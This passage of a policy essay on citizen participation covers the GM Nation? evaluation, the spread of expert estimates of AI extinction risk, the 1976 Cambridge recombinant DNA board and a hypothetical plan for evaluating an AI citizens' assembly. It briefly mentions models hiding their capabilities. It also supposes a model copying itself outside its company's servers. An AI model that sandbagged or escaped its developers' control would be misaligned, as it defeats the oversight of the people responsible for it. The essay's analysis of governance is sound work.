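The last column comes from a principal components analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. If people who felt they had their say also tended to think there was enough time, both answers probably reflect one underlying opinion. The analysis reduced the nine questions to two such opinions, or factors. One was about how well the event was run, and the other was mostly about whether it was honest and would matter.

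The split closely matches Rowe and Frewer's distinction between process criteria and acceptance criteria, except that they had counted representativeness as an acceptance criterion. The statement about having one's say correlated at 0.76 with the process factor and 0.07 with the acceptance factor. For the statement about the government taking feedback seriously, the figures were 0.05 and 0.83. The method forces the two factors to be uncorrelated, so the analysis could not have revealed a link between them. The better evidence for two separate opinions is that nearly every question belonged clearly to one factor.

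People can enjoy a well-run meeting and still think it pointless. An organiser who averaged all nine answers would get a middling score and miss that people liked the facilitation but expected to have almost no influence.

### Whether the questionnaires can be trusted

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The evaluators could not give people the same questionnaire twice, the usual test of reliability, but the two questionnaires covered the same criteria and their results mostly agreed. In the longer one, for example, 77 percent of respondents said the event had come too late.

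The questions within each of the short questionnaire's two groups were also fairly consistent, scoring 0.70 and 0.71 on a standard scale (Cronbach's alpha) where 1 is perfect consistency. The longer questionnaire's 19 questions formed six factors, three of which were consistent enough to use: the organisers' behaviour, time and information, and influence. The more detailed questions therefore did not produce the same two groups, but people's expectations of influence were still separate from their opinion of how the event was run.

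How representative the event appeared depended on the wording of the question. Only 34 percent agreed that participants were a fair cross-section of the public, but 49 percent agreed in the longer questionnaire that they were fairly typical of people "who would be affected by GM issues". GM food could affect everyone, so even a room full of campaigners could fit the second description.

To check validity, the team compared participants' answers with its observers' notes. Participants and observers agreed that the meetings were short of time and not very transparent. Most participants said they understood the task, but observers saw people who were confused about why the event took this form and what the government would do with the results. Participants had not been told the objectives of the debate and, as in Liverpool, did not notice the omission.

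The observers also corrected the complaint about information, finding that people often raised questions the booklet answered but had not had time to read it. An organiser who had only the questionnaires might have printed a longer booklet, which would have made the problem worse.

Despite these faults, the questionnaires were more useful than a satisfaction survey. Ecsite's *The First VOICES Evaluation Report*, on a later European exercise about urban waste, reports that more than 98 percent of participants thought the event was well run and about 99 percent were satisfied. Scores this high leave almost no room for a better event to score higher. At the GM meetings, agreement with the favourable statements ranged from 16 to 78 percent, so the organisers could see what had gone wrong.

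### Where the three sets of criteria agree

The next table compares the three sets. The numbers are counts of comments from people who returned the longer questionnaire. They are rough, because only one researcher sorted the comments into themes.

| What counts | Steering Board | Published criteria | Participants' comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching ordinary people | An objective | Representativeness | 65 complaints | Poor |
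| Affecting policy | An indicator | Influence | 41 called the events a waste of time | Little effect |
| Publicity | An objective | Not included | 98 complaints | Poor |
| Fair running | Part of an indicator | Independence | 19 favourable | Mostly good |
| Choosing the right questions | An objective | Not included | 12 complaints | Mixed |
| Learning | Not included | Not included | 71 favourable | Reported, but not tested |

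All three sets include reaching ordinary people and affecting policy, and the debate did badly on both. This is the evaluation's firmest finding because it holds whichever set is used. In their comments, participants also raised, unprompted, all eight of the published criteria the team used, which suggests that these criteria are not merely academics' preferences.

The published criteria did not include learning, although an earlier evaluation by Rowe of a different event had found that participants valued it. Rowe and colleagues recommend adding it. Of the 71 comments about learning, 52 were about other people's opinions and 19 about the facts of GM. Nobody tested whether participants knew more afterwards, and the observers saw them make little use of the booklets.

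*Citizen engagement processes as information systems* (2007) uses GM Nation? to illustrate a related criterion, "translation quality", meaning how effectively an exercise uses sources of knowledge. The national meetings would score badly, since the booklets went largely unread and the rushed reports at the end reduced an hour's talk to what the observers called "sound-bites".

Evaluators should filter participants' criteria before adopting them. In 46 comments, participants named the strength of feeling against GM as the best thing about the event, and in 45 they praised the chance to meet other people, especially like-minded ones. Learning is a reasonable criterion because people on either side could value it, but seeing one's own side win is not, because any sufficiently lopsided meeting would then count as a success.

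### Who took part

Two-thirds of those who answered the short questionnaire had a degree, compared with about a fifth of British adults under 75, and their average age was about 50. Their opinions were even less typical. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reports that observers counted five opponents of GM for every person who supported it or was neutral. Groups opposed to GM crops, including the National Federation of Women's Institutes, had urged their members to attend. This was legitimate at open meetings, but it made the results useless as a measure of national opinion.

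The evaluators could show this because they had commissioned their own survey. The polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people at home, starting the day after the debate ended. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent neither opposed nor supported it. While 85 percent thought too little was known about long-term effects on health, 45 percent thought GM crops could benefit consumers in future, and 56 percent thought they could benefit people in developing countries. Just over half of the active participants in the debate did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

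Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, compared the survey with the feedback forms to test for this kind of bias. The forms were much more hostile to GM. The 36,000 replies from people who chose to respond were therefore a worse guide to public opinion than the 1,363 from people the pollsters had selected. A Conservative spokesman still treated the forms as a measure of public opinion in Parliament in March 2004, when he said the debate had shown that 90 percent of the public opposed commercial cultivation.

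### How the small groups' views moved

The Steering Board set up the ten small groups partly to find out whether people who hadn't volunteered would think like those who had. Group members were less certain than the volunteers and more willing to see benefits. After two weeks of research, they were more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine, but also more worried about the risks. Most wanted delay and further tests, not a permanent ban. The Board concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage more with GM, and Times Higher Education gave a similar conclusion in its headline, *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*.

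That is too much to infer from 77 people. In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected to using them as a control group for the open debate. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* says the organisers then played down that use and stressed what the groups revealed about changing views. Even the evidence of changing views is uncertain, because no similar people filled in the form twice without taking part. Members also completed the second form at the start of their second meeting, so the change reflects their first discussion and private reading, but not the second discussion.

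MORI's polls are some evidence that outside events did not cause the change. They put national opposition to GM food at 46 percent in June 2003 and 36 percent between July and September, so national opinion seems to have been softening while the groups became more worried.

The groups' reading is a more likely cause. Members chose their own sources, and the Board noted that most relied on second-hand reports of research, often from interested parties. In Liverpool, where the programme opened with AI's opportunities, participants became more enthusiastic about AI. Both results fit the idea that people's opinions move towards whatever material they encounter. The GM result also counts against the deficit model, since the small groups learned more about GM and became more worried about it.

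### The decision on GM crops

The government announced its policy on 9 March 2004, when Beckett told the House of Commons that she opposed the commercial growing of GM beet and oilseed rape because the farm trials had found they could harm wildlife (Hansard, 2004). She agreed in principle to GM maize, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials or in some other way that did no environmental harm, and the companies would have to monitor weedkiller use and supply new evidence if they wanted to renew their licence in 2006.

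In her reply to the debate's report, Beckett accepted that people wanted caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and said the government's rules provided them. But her decisions about individual crops followed the trial results. Rowe and colleagues conclude that participants' views had no great or immediate effect, and that Britain's legal obligations as an EU member largely determined the policy.

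The resulting policy was closer to what the small groups wanted than to what the volunteers wanted. It allowed one crop, under conditions and after further tests, and ruled out a general ban. But the small groups had also asked for proof that GM crops would benefit society and not only their producers, and the government's study had found only small benefits, which went to farmers.

When the Conservative spokesman asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett answered that the commission that proposed it had wanted to explore the range of people's concerns and questions, and had never intended a referendum. She was right about the commission, and by that standard the debate did quite well. But the people at the national meetings had not heard the debate's objectives, so many of them could reasonably have expected more.

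Timing made it harder for the debate to influence the decision. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and blamed the government for allowing too little money and time. The science review, the economic study and the trial results all came out too late to inform the discussion, and most participants thought the debate itself came too late to affect the decision. Horlick-Jones, quoted in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), also thought such debates needed more careful design, more time and a little more money.

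### Trust and pressure after the debate

Neither the Steering Board nor the published criteria included public trust as a goal, but ministers had embraced dialogue partly to restore it. In the MORI survey, 55 percent of respondents disagreed that they felt confident in the government's regulation of GM food, up from 41 percent a year earlier. The debate probably did not cause the rise, since most respondents had taken no part in it, but it did not restore confidence either.

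People thought better of public debate as a method than of the government that sponsored it. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon 2004) reports that 77 percent of respondents to the same survey thought debates like GM Nation? would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies. The share who wanted to be consulted personally about GM food rose from 27 to 45 percent in a year. An evaluator who asked only about trust in government would have missed this demand for more debates.

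Campaigners could be more satisfied than anyone else, because the open meetings gave them a national platform and the official report recorded little support for early commercial growing of GM crops. Levidow (2022) questions the assumption, built into criteria such as Rowe and Frewer's, that state-sponsored exercises exist to promote democracy. He also counts protests, boycotts and crop sabotage as public participation. On his view, the official debate was one part of a longer dispute, and perhaps not the most effective part, since pressure from shoppers had already led shops to take a GM tomato paste off their shelves.

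The maize was never grown commercially in Britain. Bayer CropScience withdrew after winning qualified approval, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reported. The company said the conditions made the crop uneconomic. Opponents of GM got the outcome they wanted, but little of the credit belongs to the debate, because Beckett had based those conditions on the farm trials and on changes in the use of weedkillers.

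## Whether lay participants can judge a risk that experts dispute

When people argued about GM crops in 2003, the government was already testing the plants on farms, and the results could have proved some of them wrong. Nobody can run a trial to find out whether advanced AI will cause human extinction. An evaluator therefore can't judge an assembly on AI by whether its members got the answer right, although many people would want to know that about non-experts who had spent a few days on a technical danger.

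Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not settle which participants judged the risk better. Suppose one participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 percent and another at 50 percent, and the century ends without one. That outcome had a probability of 95 percent on the first estimate and 50 percent on the second, so it favours the first participant by less than two to one. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence will come too late to help anyone.

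Evaluators cannot check participants' answers against expert opinion, as they could in a quiz on settled science, because experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk range from 0 to 100 percent.

### The spread of expert estimates

The most frequently quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 of them answered the question on extinction or permanent disempowerment that the Harvard survey later adapted, giving a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

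Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the "doomer" point of view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result by noting that four differently worded questions got similar answers, with medians of 5 percent on three and 10 percent on the other. This addresses the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the figure, but not the absence of people like Dietterich. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about one in seven answered.

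Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested that existential risk was not their greatest worry. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation next year.

Newer estimates are no closer together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026)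 used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects figures that individual researchers have given.

| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
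| Mean of an expert panel, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm within five years | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | More than 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, no date given | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
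| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% (reported) | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |

The rows measure different things. The Delphi panel's figure is higher than the forecasters' partly because a $100 billion loss counts as a catastrophe on its scale, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause a loss that large without threatening anyone's survival. An organiser who read these numbers to an assembly without the definitions would mislead it.

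Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A majority can support a policy without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is, because someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent may both want to slow down.

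Further debate has not brought experts' estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament in which participants could win money for persuading one another, and few changed their minds. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and the use of nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably comes from how people think about disaster in general. A citizens' assembly is unlikely to resolve this disagreement in four days.

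Participants who consult chatbots could miss the disagreement altogether. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. About a fifth of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers were probably a blend of what people have written. A participant who asked three chatbots to check a speaker's figure would get similar answers and might conclude that the experts agreed too.

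### Facts and values

The factual questions are how likely an AI catastrophe is, how it would happen, and how much a given safeguard would reduce the chance. The value questions are how much danger is acceptable and who may impose it on everyone else, and technical expertise in AI gives nobody special authority on those. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them. People who bear a risk that others create have a strong claim to help decide how much of it is acceptable.

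A decision about values can also determine whether the experts' dispute matters. Suppose an assembly decides that AI developers as a group may not expose the world to more than a 1 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The median expert forecast is 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Both exceed the limit, so if the assembly accepts those forecasts, it doesn't need to know how fast AI will advance. It would need to know if the limit were 5 percent, because only the rapid-progress forecast exceeds that. Someone who agreed with LeCun that the chance is effectively zero would conclude that developers were within either limit. A regulator also couldn't use a forecast for the whole industry to decide whether to license one company's next model.

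Opponents of public involvement focus on the factual part of judging a risk. Stephen Breyer, then an American federal judge, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm pushes Congress and regulators to spend enormous sums on tiny risks and neglect larger ones. He wanted a small, insulated group of officials to set priorities. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, accepts that people without scientific qualifications can have real expertise, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did, but argues that only people with such expertise should take part in the technical side of a decision.

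An outsider's main difficulty is knowing which dissent to take seriously. When physicists announced in 2016 that they had detected gravitational waves, critics soon posted papers with alternative explanations on a website for unorthodox physics. Specialists knew they could ignore these papers, but a lay reader comparing them with the physicists' own would have had trouble seeing why. This difficulty is smaller for AI risk, where leading researchers are on both sides. Hinton and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, disagree about the risk of extinction. But participants would still face the difficulty with narrower claims, such as whether a particular test can detect a model that is hiding its capabilities.

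Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make nearly the opposite complaint, that a small group of specialists has too much say. In *Democratising Risk* (2021) they argue that the study of existential risk grew up among a small, unrepresentative group whose ethics gave great weight to the far future and to a technologically advanced destiny for humanity. These beliefs affected how the field defined its subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of an existential catastrophe includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, so a peaceful civilisation that never developed advanced technology could count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object to a minority's ethics guiding decisions that affect everybody. They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from those ethics and open the assessment of risk to democratic judgement.

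The 2023 survey is a modest example of the problem, because its question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment with a single probability. Members of the public might see a great difference between dying and living under the control of machines, so an assembly could ask experts to estimate the two separately.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Breyer, Collins and Evans are mostly concerned with who should estimate a danger, while Cremer and Kemp are mostly concerned with who should define it and decide which risks to take. Cremer and Kemp also think wider participation would improve the estimates. But if specialists think too much alike, consulting a wider range of specialists is at least as likely to help as asking people chosen by lottery for a probability.

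Facts and values are hard to separate completely. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence someone needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A manufacturer should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, the claim that an AI model is safe enough to release sounds like a technical finding but includes a decision about how much evidence is enough, so specialists who make that decision alone are deciding a question of value.

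### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide how much evidence of safety to demand from scientists at Harvard and MIT. The dispute was over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 biologists had called for a pause in some experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. After crowded public hearings, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research, later extended by three months, and asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board.

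Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would compete to sway the rest. He also rejected a board of scientists. A dispute among scientists had brought the issue to the council, he wrote, and it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views. He therefore chose residents from different walks of life. Their narrow charge was to consider whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city.

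*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of the left-wing group Science for the People, lists a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, an engineer, a businessman, a saleswoman, a homemaker and a university teacher among the board's members. The city's acting health commissioner, who first chaired the board, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The members were not a representative sample of the population, since Sullivan picked them himself and two had sat on the city council. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, was aligned with Science for the People, which wanted tighter control of the research.

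The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. It worked for more than four months, whereas the Liverpool assembly on AI had four days. Members ran the inquiry rather like a court, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that scientists had to prove the research safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". The board did not apply that standard literally, since no new research could meet it, and unanimously recommended that the work go ahead with precautions beyond the NIH's.

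The council turned the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), the NIH guidelines became binding on everyone who did such work in the city. Laboratories also had to:

- write a safety manual and train all their staff
- include a community representative and technicians on their safety committees
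- use specially weakened organisms in P3 experiments
- monitor, as far as they could, whether the organisms survived in laboratory workers' bodies
- investigate unusual illnesses among those workers and report them to the city.

A new city committee would inspect the laboratories, and the health commissioner could close any that broke the rules. The ordinance banned experiments that the NIH considered too hazardous for the weakened organisms and P3 laboratories to contain.

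The Harvard Crimson describes the board's conditions as only slightly tighter than the national ones, while Park and Thacher call them significantly stricter. The conditions did restrict some work, since the MIT virologist David Baltimore complained to his provost that Cambridge forbade research the NIH allowed.

### How people later judged the board

Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard biologists who disagreed about the research, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald's praise means more because he was a critic of the research and the board had let it proceed. Praise from both sides is useful evidence when nobody knows the right answer, although a panel could also win it by avoiding hard questions.

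Krimsky, writing as a former member, thought the board had proved that citizens could grasp a technically complex debate and reach a sensible decision. He said members noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, theory or a narrow set of data, and that some doubted tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. To see this, members had to judge whether the evidence supported the presenters' confidence, but they did not have to estimate the probability of an epidemic. A careful juror can sometimes make that kind of judgment without being able to do the science.

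Park and Thacher gave much of the credit to local scientists and technicians who opposed the research and could explain to the board where the official case was weak. An assembly on AI would need critics who know the AI laboratories equally well.

Park and Thacher also criticised the board for staying within its charge, and so not asking who would profit from genetic engineering or what people might use it for. Decades later, George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, said the debate had dealt almost entirely with accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse, including bioterrorism. The board acknowledged wider philosophical issues that it had no authority to settle, and insisted that the balance of risk and benefit must not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". If a public panel on AI were given a similarly narrow charge, such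 as considering only accidental loss of control, it would leave out some of the worst possibilities.

Fifty years later, Cambridge Day (2026) reported that nobody had linked a public health crisis to the research in Cambridge or anywhere else, and that 130 biotech companies held permits in the city. This suggests that the board was right to let the work proceed. The record doesn't show whether the extra precautions were needed, because it would look the same whether they had prevented an accident or there had been nothing to prevent. So only part of the board's judgement can be checked, even after fifty years and for a hazard that scientists could study in small experiments.

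The permits are also evidence against the fear that public involvement drives research away. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) describe the ordinance as the most restrictive in the country and argue that it unexpectedly made the city attractive to business. Scheffler similarly found in the papers of Biogen, an early biotech company, that its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the political battle there was over, while neighbouring towns might still start one. AI developers might react differently, because a company racing to release a model values settled rules less than a company choosing a site for a building.

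### Dividing the work between assemblies and specialists

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, divides AI governance into four tasks and assigns assemblies only those that require value judgements. The last column of the table gives the nearest arrangement in Cambridge.

| Task | Who should do it, according to the essay | Nearest arrangement in Cambridge |
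|---|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear | An assembly, in advance | The board set conditions for the research |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | Specialists | Laboratories investigated unusual illnesses and reported them to the city |
| Choosing an emergency response | Officials, within limits that an assembly has helped to set | The health commissioner could close a laboratory |
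| Judging whether institutions acted legitimately | An assembly, afterwards | None for ordinary residents, though a city committee inspected laboratories |

The essay gives three reasons for keeping assemblies away from diagnosis: assemblies are slow, they lack specialised knowledge, and telling them enough to do the job might spread dangerous information. An incident in Cambridge supports the first two. On 4 June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink. City officials needed water samples from the sewers quickly, and 75 hours of testimony would not have helped them.

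But the 1976 board also spent months, in no emergency, examining technical evidence to decide whether the specialists' confidence was justified, which the essay doesn't list. An assembly that only announced how much risk it would tolerate, and left specialists to judge whether a company was within the limit, would leave out the most useful thing the Cambridge residents did. An assembly that sets limits in advance should therefore also ask the specialists how they would know that a company had exceeded them.

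The division is also weak where one task depends on another. Limits on emergency action apply only once somebody has declared an emergency, and under this scheme a specialist decides whether there is one. In the Biogen case, the company's own president was sampling the drains. Suppose an AI company finds signs that a model has copied itself outside the company's servers, and its engineers judge that the logs are probably wrong. How sure they must be before dismissing the signs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as in Rudner's example of the drug. An assembly could set that standard in advance, without reading the logs, by requiring the company to treat a suspected escape as real until outside evaluators have ruled it out.

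### The effect of speed

The Cambridge board had time because the moratorium stopped the research while the board worked. Without a similar pause, an assembly on AI would hear evidence about models that companies would replace before it reported. Optimistic and pessimistic participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey agreed that faster progress also raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

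Decisions about values go out of date more slowly than decisions about technology. A rule that no company may release a system that could help an amateur cause a pandemic would still make sense after several generations of models, while a rule about model size might be outdated within one. The Cambridge ordinance adopted the NIH guidelines together with any later amendments, but the city's committee had to approve any change that moved an experiment to a lower level of containment. An assembly on AI could recommend the same arrangement for companies' safety policies, which the companies can rewrite whenever they like.

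Such arrangements need upkeep. According to Scheffler, another ordinance accidentally repealed the Cambridge rules in 1978, and apparently no one noticed until Biogen wrote to the city about opening a laboratory. By 1979 the committee had lost too many members to enforce anything.

Emergencies raise a different problem because nobody can foresee them in detail. A vague limit such as "the response must be proportionate" permits almost anything, and a precise one may forbid the step that would help. Limits on procedure avoid much of this difficulty. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. An assembly could have decided in advance who must approve such an order, when it lapses unless renewed, and how soon the government must publish its reasons, without knowing which model would cause the alarm. The question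 is likely to come up again. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Reviewing conduct afterwards also has a limit, since no assembly will review a decision that led to extinction or a permanent loss of control. An assembly could review near misses and routine decisions to release a model, which would show whether an institution was keeping to the agreed limits while there was still time to correct it. An organiser who waited for a serious incident before convening a review would miss most of this evidence.

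### The effect of secrecy

An assembly can't set limits on work it has never heard of. Harvard announced the laboratory as a renovation in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper and did not mention recombinant DNA. A city councillor found out what was planned because worried scientists invited her to a meeting. AI companies can test and use a powerful model internally before the public knows it exists, so an assembly would depend on insiders in the same way unless the law required companies to disclose such models.

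Secrecy does more damage to the review, because the institution under review often controls the evidence. Some of that evidence is dangerous to share, such as details of how a model helped design a pathogen. Other material is only embarrassing or useful to competitors, and participants can't tell from a blacked-out page which kind they are missing.

An intermediary can help, as METR did when it checked Anthropic's public claim against the private risk report without disclosing what the company wanted to protect. The assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would depend on evaluators in this way. British courts have a more formal version of this role, in which a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of someone who may not see it. An assembly could appoint its own advocate to read the full record and report whether the institution's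 public account was misleading. Members would still have to take her word, and the rules that gave her access would probably also stop her from explaining her reasons. But they would have chosen her themselves, which is better than relying on an evaluator whose access the company can withdraw.

An assembly can decide beforehand what should happen when evidence is missing. It might recommend that a company be allowed to withhold information that outside evaluators consider essential, but that regulators then treat its claim of safety as unproven and delay the release. A government would have to make the rule binding, as the city council did in Cambridge.

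## An evaluation plan for a citizens' assembly on frontier AI

Suppose a government is preparing a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and wants advice on when companies should have to slow its development. The science ministry asks 100 people chosen by lottery to meet over six weekends and report before ministers settle the text. This assembly is hypothetical, as are the pass marks and example scores below. The plan borrows many of its methods from citizens' assemblies on climate policy. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) reports about 20 national climate assemblies and more than 170 local ones, mostly in Europe.

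If the ministry asks "When should development slow down?", it assumes that development should slow down at some point, and people asked for solutions seldom answer that none are needed. Pfeffer and his colleagues compared 490 recommendations from six climate assemblies with government policy. Two-thirds went further than the policy, and only one recommendation fell short of it. The members may have had good reasons, but an assembly on AI would be weak evidence of public support for a slowdown if its members had no way to reject one. The ministry should ask whether companies should ever have to slow down and, if so, what should trigger it.

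### Goals that fit the task

The ministry wants to know what a cross-section of the public would advise after hearing the arguments. Members therefore have to understand both sides, know how strong the evidence is and deliberate fairly. The ministry is about to make the decision it has asked about, so influence on that decision is a reasonable test of the assembly's success. It would be less reasonable if all the companies were abroad, because the government could then control little more than the sale and use of their models at home. If so, the ministry should tell members.

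Higher trust in the ministry or the companies is a bad goal, since members may learn things that ought to lower it. Public pressure is also a bad goal, because an organiser who wanted the assembly to alarm the country would have a reason to tilt the evidence, and assemblies don't seem especially good at persuading outsiders. In four survey experiments summarised by Pfeffer, three American and one German, an assembly's endorsement raised support for a carbon tax no more than one from the government or an environmental group, while scientists' endorsements had the largest average effect. Scientists agree about climate change far more than AI researchers agree about extinction, so scientists' endorsements may not have the same advantage on AI risk.

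Evaluators can't mark the recommendations right or wrong, or treat a change of opinion as success. The assembly could advise against any slowdown in AI development and still pass every test.

### Six measures

The ministry and the evaluators should publish the goals and pass marks before recruitment starts, which the organisers of GM Nation? failed to do.

| Goal | Measure | When | Who measures it | What counts as failure |
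|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of both sides | Sound reasons each person can give for and against a slowdown | Before the first session, after the last and six months later | Two coders who don't know who wrote each answer, or when | Fewer than half the members can give two reasons for each side at the end |
| Calibration | Twenty factual questions, with a confidence rating for each answer | The same three dates | Evaluators, using questions that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both accept | The gap between members' confidence and their accuracy grows |
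| Fair process | Make-up of the group, speaking time and time given to each side | Recruitment and every session | Observers at every table | One side gets under 40% of expert time without a published reason, or the report includes something members did not approve |
| Independence from AI companies | A public register of money, contacts and edits | From the first planning meeting to the final report | An oversight committee that includes people for and against a slowdown | A company pays for the assembly, picks a speaker or changes a text |
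| Written reply | A published answer to each recommendation | Three months after the report | Evaluators | No reply, or a refusal without a reason |
| Changed decision | Comparison with what the government had planned | After one year and two years | Researchers who read drafts and interview officials | No recommendation that departed from the government's plans changed anything |

The evaluators should report six separate verdicts, because the organisers are responsible for how the assembly runs and the ministry is responsible for what happens to the assembly's advice.

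The plan follows the sequence in the OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021): process design, discussion, then the sponsor's response. The guidelines leave long-term effects mostly to future research. *Assessing the effectiveness of climate assemblies* (2025) tries to fill this gap. It draws on 94 indicators from 12 earlier approaches and groups its own indicators under inputs, process, outcomes and impact. Its "independence and power balance" criterion checks funding records, rules of procedure and interviews for signs that sponsors or experts are controlling the members.

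Organisers tried this framework in Catalonia, the German municipality of Edermünde and Riga in 2024 and 2025. In Riga, it showed that members were not clear enough about how their recommendations would affect city policy. But the pilots are too recent to test the indicators of impact. The "high potential" for policy uptake that the paper records for Catalonia is a forecast.

Two parts of the climate framework would not suit AI. First, it judges deliberation partly by how satisfied participants are, and the residents' assembly in Liverpool showed that satisfied people can miss a slanted programme. Second, one outcome it looks for is a stronger belief among members that collective action can reduce climate risks. That is defensible for climate change, where the basic science is settled, but an equivalent measure for AI would reward an assembly for adopting one side's view.

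The plan measures understanding by argument repertoire, the reasons a member can give on each side of a question. A member might write that safety tests lag behind the models and, on the other side, that a slowdown would delay new medicines. For calibration, the quiz could ask for AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction in the 2023 survey, or what would make a particular company pause under its own policy. Suppose members get 55 percent of the answers right and are 60 percent sure on average at the start, then get 70 percent right and are 90 percent sure at the end. They know more, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy has grown from 5 points to 20, so they fail on calibration.

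To assess the fairness of the process, observers would compare the programme with what speakers said, as the Liverpool evaluators did. The OECD suggests using transcripts to compare how long members of different groups speak. The organisers should also recruit by opinion of AI as well as by age or education, so that the assembly includes realistic numbers of people who fear AI and people who love it.

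AI companies have to appear as witnesses because they hold much of the evidence, but they should not choose what members hear. The register should list gifts, such as free use of a model, and every request for evidence that a company or the ministry refused. It should also include campaign groups with a position on a slowdown.

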